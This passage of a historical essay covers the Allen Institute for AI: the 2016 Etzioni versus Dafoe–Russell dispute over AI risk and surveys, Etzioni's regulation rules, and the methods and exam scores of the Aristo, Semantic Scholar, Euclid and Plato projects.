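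Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey. It is decent evidence that few leading researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence before 2041, and its response rate was better than the 31 percent of Bostrom's surveys. But it cannot show that those researchers thought AI was safe. Nor does it support Etzioni's "hundreds of years", because fellows who expected superintelligence in 30 years had to give the same answer as those who expected it in 300.

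They also had an answer to his point about autonomy. They argued that even a machine without a will of its own is dangerous if it is better at pursuing an objective than the people who gave it that objective, because those people may have specified it badly and may not be able to undo the result. Etzioni and Weld had worked on a modest version of this problem in 1994, and the argument in Etzioni's 2014 essay does not resolve it.

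Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions ignore benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity might become cheap. The benefits matter in deciding whether to build AI, but they are no reason to avoid studying its risks. Dafoe and Russell also drew a weaker comparison with September 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" and, within a day, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about their own field, but a single case doesn't show how often that happens.

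Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that data was needed and that the media had distorted Bostrom's work. He did not address the objection that his survey had left out the question of danger.

### Warning signs and rules

Dafoe and Russell wanted work on safety to start well in advance. In February 2020 Etzioni proposed a way to tell when it would become urgent, in an MIT Technology Review essay called "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He suggested watching for "canaries", new abilities that would give early warning as the birds once did in coal mines. He rejected the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because human-level AI would already exist by the time a machine passed it. His candidates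 were programs that could formulate learning problems for themselves, fully self-driving cars, and AI doctors. He thought there would still be ample time after these appeared to design off-switches and agree on limits. His plan depends on that assumption, but he had no evidence for it.

In October 2026 Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its system had correctly diagnosed 83 percent of a set of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. The next month a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Superintelligence may still not arrive until after 2041, as most of the fellows expected, but "hundreds of years" now looks badly wrong.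 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally gives a basic form of human-level AI a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

Etzioni's proposals for regulation dealt with nearer problems. In January 2017 Forbes ran a piece featuring him under the headline "Why Regulating AI Is A Mistake". By September he was setting out rules of his own in The New York Times, in "How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence". He wanted to regulate what AI systems do in the world and leave research alone, and he offered three rules:

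- An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, so that a company cannot escape blame by pointing to its software.
- It must make clear that it is not human.
- It must not keep or disclose confidential information without explicit permission from the source.

The main strength of these rules is that courts and regulators could apply them to existing products. They would do little about the danger that worried Dafoe and Russell, since holding an operator liable after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. Etzioni went on to publish a Hippocratic oath for people who work on AI in March 2018, and in July 2019 he argued in The Hill that the basis for an international AI treaty already existed.

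## What did the institute bet on first, and how did the bets turn out?

Ai2's flagship project in its early years was Aristo, a program meant to pass school science exams. Clark and his colleagues planned it as a second attempt at Project Halo's goal and named it to suggest Aristotle as a child. As in Halo, they would test the program on an exam it had not seen, and they wanted it to be able to explain its answers. They changed most of the rest, as *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) recounts.

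Halo had started with college chemistry and needed people to translate or reword every question, while Aristo started with questions for nine- and ten-year-olds and had to take them exactly as written. Aristo was meant to extract most of its knowledge from text automatically, with machine learning in a central role. For example, MIT Technology Review (2015) reported that Aristo could work out in which season a rabbit's fur is thickest, because it had learned from a study guide that bears grow thicker coats in winter and it also knew that rabbits are mammals.

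The team's main measure was the Regents exam, New York State's standardized school test. They used only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. According to Clark and Etzioni's *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (2016), 45 to 65 percent of Regents science questions need a diagram, depending on the exam. Aristo's scores therefore cover at most about half of each exam.

### One question through the early system

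*Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge* (Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, 2016) uses a fourth-grade question to explain an early version of Aristo that combined three methods. The question is which month has the longest period of daylight in New York State, and the choices are June, March, December and September.

The first method was text search. For each month, the program sent the question and the month together to a search engine, which looked through sentences from the web, textbooks and a Regents study guide. The program then chose the month with the best-matching sentence. This works well if somebody has written that New York's days are longest in June, but otherwise a sentence about December in New York may match just as well.

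The second method used word statistics. The program measured how strongly each word or short phrase x in the question went with each word or phrase y in an answer, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the frequencies of the two phrases in a large body of text, and p(x, y) is how often they occur close together. If the phrases were unrelated, the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm 0. The program averaged this logarithm over all the pairs, using 50 billion words of web pages, and chose the month with the highest average. It did not use the sentences' meaning, so a page about the shortest day of the year could also raise the score for December.

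The third method, TableILP, came closest to Halo. It reasoned over tables in which each row was a fact in ordinary words. One table paired countries with hemispheres and might contain the row (United States, Northern). Another listed hemispheres, orbital events and months, with rows such as (North, Summer Solstice, June). The program looked for cells that connected the question's words to one of the answers. For the New York question, the connection runs from New York to the northern hemisphere, from the longest day to the summer solstice, and from those two to June. If the question had named New Zealand, the same method should have led through the southern hemisphere to December.

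To find the best connection, the program turned the search into an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

maximise w · x, subject to Ax ≤ b

Each entry of x is 1 if the program uses a particular row, cell or link and 0 if it does not. The weights w reward close matches between words and penalise every extra table or row. The constraints Ax ≤ b require, among other things, that the chosen pieces be connected and lead to a single answer. A typical question produced about 1,000 variables and 4,400 constraints and took four seconds.

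Finally, the program used logistic regression, a formula whose weights the researchers fitted on practice questions, to combine the scores from all three methods with some properties of the table solution. It chose the month with the highest combined score as its answer.

On 129 unseen fourth-grade Regents questions, text search scored 58.5 percent, word statistics 60.7 and the tables 61.5. Together they scored 69.0. With so few questions, a difference of less than about nine points isn't statistically significant at the 95 percent level, so the three methods effectively tied. The tables still helped where word statistics failed. TableILP, which used the tables, correctly answered 27 of 50 questions that word statistics got wrong, about twice what guessing would give.

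But long chains of reasoning were rare. On average TableILP used 2.3 rows from 1.3 tables, so most answers drew on several facts in a single table, and the daylight question was unusually demanding. People also designed the 65 main tables by hand, using the practice questions and study guides, and filled them partly by hand. TableILP scored 85 percent on the practice questions, 23.5 points more than on the unseen ones, while the other two methods scored only 12 or 13 points lower on the unseen questions. AURA's chemistry expert had also fitted the knowledge too closely to the practice questions.

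### Scores up to 2016

An earlier combination, which also reasoned with rules extracted automatically from text, had scored 71.3 percent on the same kind of fourth-grade questions (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2016, *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions*). That was 23.8 points higher than the team's previous attempt, which had relied on logical rules with probabilities attached.

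By spring 2016, Aristo averaged 75 percent on unseen Regents questions for grade 4, 63 percent for grade 8 (ages 13 to 14) and 41 percent for grade 12, the last year of high school. It scored 65 percent on fourth-grade questions from several states, somewhat lower than on the Regents questions, which its builders knew best. Clark and Etzioni wrote that no system came close to passing a complete fourth-grade exam, including its diagrams.

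Ai2 also wanted to know whether outsiders could do better. From October 2015 to February 2016 it ran a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $80,000 in prizes. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes the results. Ai2 licensed 5,083 eighth-grade multiple-choice questions from private test providers and gave contestants 2,500 of them for training. For the final test, it hid the other 2,583 among more than 18,000 artificial questions so that nobody could answer by hand. 780 teams took part, and 170 submitted a final program.

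Chaim Linhart of Israel won with 59.31 percent. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, and a plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7. The next two entries finished within about a point of the winner, and all three relied mainly on text search. Linhart combined 15 models built by gradient boosting, a technique that adds up many small decision rules, each correcting the errors of those before it. He estimated that search alone could reach 55 percent. The remaining points came from features of the questions unrelated to science, such as the length of an answer or the presence of "none of the above".

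The three winners agreed that scoring 80 percent or more would require deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge, which was also the assumption behind Aristo.

### The 2019 result

In September 2019 Ai2 announced that Aristo had scored 91.6 percent on the grade 8 Regents exam and 83.5 percent on grade 12. The tests still left out questions with diagrams or written answers. The team had added Google's language model BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and about 10,000 books, and RoBERTa, a stronger version from Facebook. Ai2 researchers had helped start this line of work in 2018 with a model called ELMo.

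The team trained the models further on reading-comprehension exams and science questions. For each possible answer, Aristo then retrieved related sentences, gave them to the model along with the question and the answer, and got back a confidence score. Clark and colleagues compared this with the older methods, each working alone:

| Method | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 67% | 41% |
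| Word statistics | 69% | 47% |
| Reasoning over facts extracted from text | 61% | 35% |
| Weighing how far several sentences imply an answer | 69% | 56% |
| BERT | 87% | 75% |
| RoBERTa | 88% | 82% |
| All methods combined | 92% | 84% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the language models. Adding every other method to RoBERTa gained four more correct answers out of 119 on grade 8, and eight out of 632 on grade 12. The paper compares its grade 8 result with the 59.3 percent that won the Kaggle contest, but the contest used different questions. Aristo's own 63 percent on the grade 8 Regents in 2016 is a fairer starting point, and its score still rose nearly 29 points from there in three years.

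Ai2 was right in its original bet that a program could get the knowledge it needed from text, without biologists typing it in, but wrong to expect that the program would have to store this knowledge as explicit facts and reason over them step by step. The method that did this most directly, a successor to TableILP that used automatically extracted facts, scored lowest in the table on both exams.

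This made answers harder to explain. TableILP could show the table rows that led it to answer "June", much as Halo's programs could list the rules they had used. A language model gives a confidence score, and the retrieved sentences show only what text it was given. Clark and colleagues wrote that explaining answers in natural language and discussing them with a user were still largely beyond the technology of the time.

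The researchers argued that Aristo's models were doing some kind of reasoning. One of their questions, also used in the Kaggle contest, asks how city administrators can encourage people to save energy. Aristo correctly chose lower bus and subway fares over cheaper gasoline. When the researchers changed the options to higher fares and more expensive gasoline, it switched to gasoline. They then tested such skills systematically, without training Aristo for the tests. It scored 94 percent on simple questions containing "not" and 98 percent on questions that combined two conditions, such as who is both big and blue. On pairs of questions in which one reversed the other, it got both right 67 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

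Aristo was much worse at counting. Given a short story in which someone picks up and drops things, it correctly said how many objects the person was holding only 6 percent of the time. It usually picked "three", which was rarely correct. On a science question about how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth, it retrieved several sentences giving 27.3 days but still chose "365 days" over "30 days". These failures suggest that Aristo lacked a general ability to reason, but its scores on negation and reversal were too high to be explained by word matching alone.

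### The dispute over exams

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had predicted this kind of unevenness. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2014), he argued that exam writers leave out what every child knows because there is no point in testing it. A computer may lack that knowledge. No exam includes questions such as whether a watermelon will fit into a sandwich bag if you fold it, or how long a dead cow will take to come back to life.

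Davis also found flaws in the Regents exam itself. One question gave the noon temperature on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees and asked for the fifth. The expected answer is 54. A program needs only a rule for continuing number sequences to get it right, and would get it wrong if it recognised that weather doesn't follow such a pattern. Questions also resembled each other from year to year, so a program trained on some years would score misleadingly well on others. The public would also be quick to assume that a program that passed a child's exam was as intelligent as a child.

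Clark and Etzioni replied that exams often test common sense indirectly. In one Regents question, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical one in a dark room, and the program has to say what the experiment tests. This is easier if it knows that a sunny window provides light and a dark room doesn't. They also thought that researchers who wrote their own common-sense tests would build in their own ideas of what common sense is. Exams came from outside the field, covered many kinds of problems, ranged from easy to hard, and let researchers compare programs with people.

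In *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, Davis (2015) proposed an alternative, multiple-choice tests written specially for machines. The questions would cover time, causes, the human body, collections of objects, and impossible or pointless situations.

Davis made the stronger argument about what a high score means. Aristo could earn an A on the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade exam and still fail at counting to three, and Clark and colleagues themselves cited his criticism and called exams only a partial test of intelligence. The exams were still useful because the questions stayed the same while the methods changed, which let Ai2 see clearly that language models had overtaken its original approach.

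Both sides misjudged what it would take to pass. Davis had thought that success would almost certainly need major advances in representing knowledge and reasoning with it. Clark and Etzioni allowed that existing data-driven techniques might be enough, given more data and computing power, but wrote that this would be "a startling result". The techniques of 2019 were new, but they were data-driven, and the result was close to the one Clark and Etzioni had called startling.

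School science exams have since become too easy to tell strong systems apart. In 2018 Ai2 published the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a collection of school science questions. Its harder part contains only questions that methods based on text search and word statistics answered incorrectly. Aristo scored 64 percent on that part in 2019, and OpenAI reported 96 percent for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers moved on to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by the end of 2025 the best models had passed 90 percent on its most widely used portion. Leading models can now read diagrams, so testing them would no longer require leaving out half the exam.

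### Semantic Scholar

Ai2 opened Semantic Scholar, its free search engine, on 2 November 2015. It covered just over three million papers, all in computer science, according to Ai2's *First AI-Based Scientific Search Engine Speeds Research Process* (2015). The institute then had slightly more than 35 researchers and engineers. Etzioni described the service as a first step towards programs that would connect separate studies and suggest new hypotheses.

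One of its distinctive features was a way of telling influential citations from passing ones. Most search engines count every citation equally, although authors often mention a paper only in a survey of related work. For *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015), an expert labeled 465 citations in papers on language processing and found that only 14.6 percent were important, meaning that the new paper used or extended the earlier work.

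The researchers then trained a program on these labels. Its inputs were how often a paper cites the earlier work and in which sections, whether the two papers share an author, and whether phrases such as "we used" appear near the citation. A citation in the methods section is a better sign of influence than one under related work. The number of citations in each section was the most useful input, and similarity between the two abstracts was the least useful.

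The program found 90 percent of the important citations, and 65 percent of those it marked as important were. That is accurate enough to help a reader decide what to look at first, but too rough for judging a scientist's career. The test was small and covered a single field.

Semantic Scholar grew beyond that field. It held ten million articles before it added biomedicine in 2017, according to *Semantic Scholar* (2018), a review in the Journal of the Medical Library Association. It now covers more than 200 million papers from all areas of science. It reached more people outside AI research than any other early project, and it did not depend on solving machine reasoning first.

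### Euclid and Plato

Euclid was Ai2's project on mathematics. Its geometry program, GeoS, attempted questions from the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, that combine text with a drawing. In one question, a circle with centre O has a radius of 5, CE is 2, and the diameter AC is perpendicular to the chord BD. The task is to find the length of BD. Only the drawing shows that E is the point where AC crosses BD.

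GeoS turned the text into formal statements such as IsDiameter(AC) and Equals(RadiusOf(O), 5), checked possible readings against the drawing, and solved for the missing length. For the last step, a person would first find that OE is 5 − 2 = 3. Triangle OEB has a right angle at E and a longest side of 5, so BE is √(25 − 9) = 4 and BD is twice that, or 8.

Clark and Etzioni report that GeoS scored 49 percent on unseen official SAT questions and 61 percent on practice questions. A companion program solved over 70 percent of arithmetic story problems that reduce to a single equation. Both programs translated a question into formal statements before solving it, a step Halo's questioners had done by hand. Geometry suited this approach better than biology because a small set of formal terms covers most of the content of a geometry question.

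Plato's researchers wanted to extract knowledge from images and video because they thought much of what people know about the world never gets written down. For *Hollywood in Homes* (2016), Sigurdsson and colleagues paid people over the internet to write short scripts about everyday activities and act them out at home. The resulting collection, Charades, contained 9,848 videos of 267 people, which other researchers could use to train and test programs that recognise actions. Ai2's vision researchers also worked on the school diagrams that Aristo skipped. In *A Diagram Is Worth a Dozen Images* (2016), Kembhavi and colleagues collected about 5,000 diagrams with 15,000 multiple-choice questions, and their best program answered fewer than 40 percent of the questions correctly.
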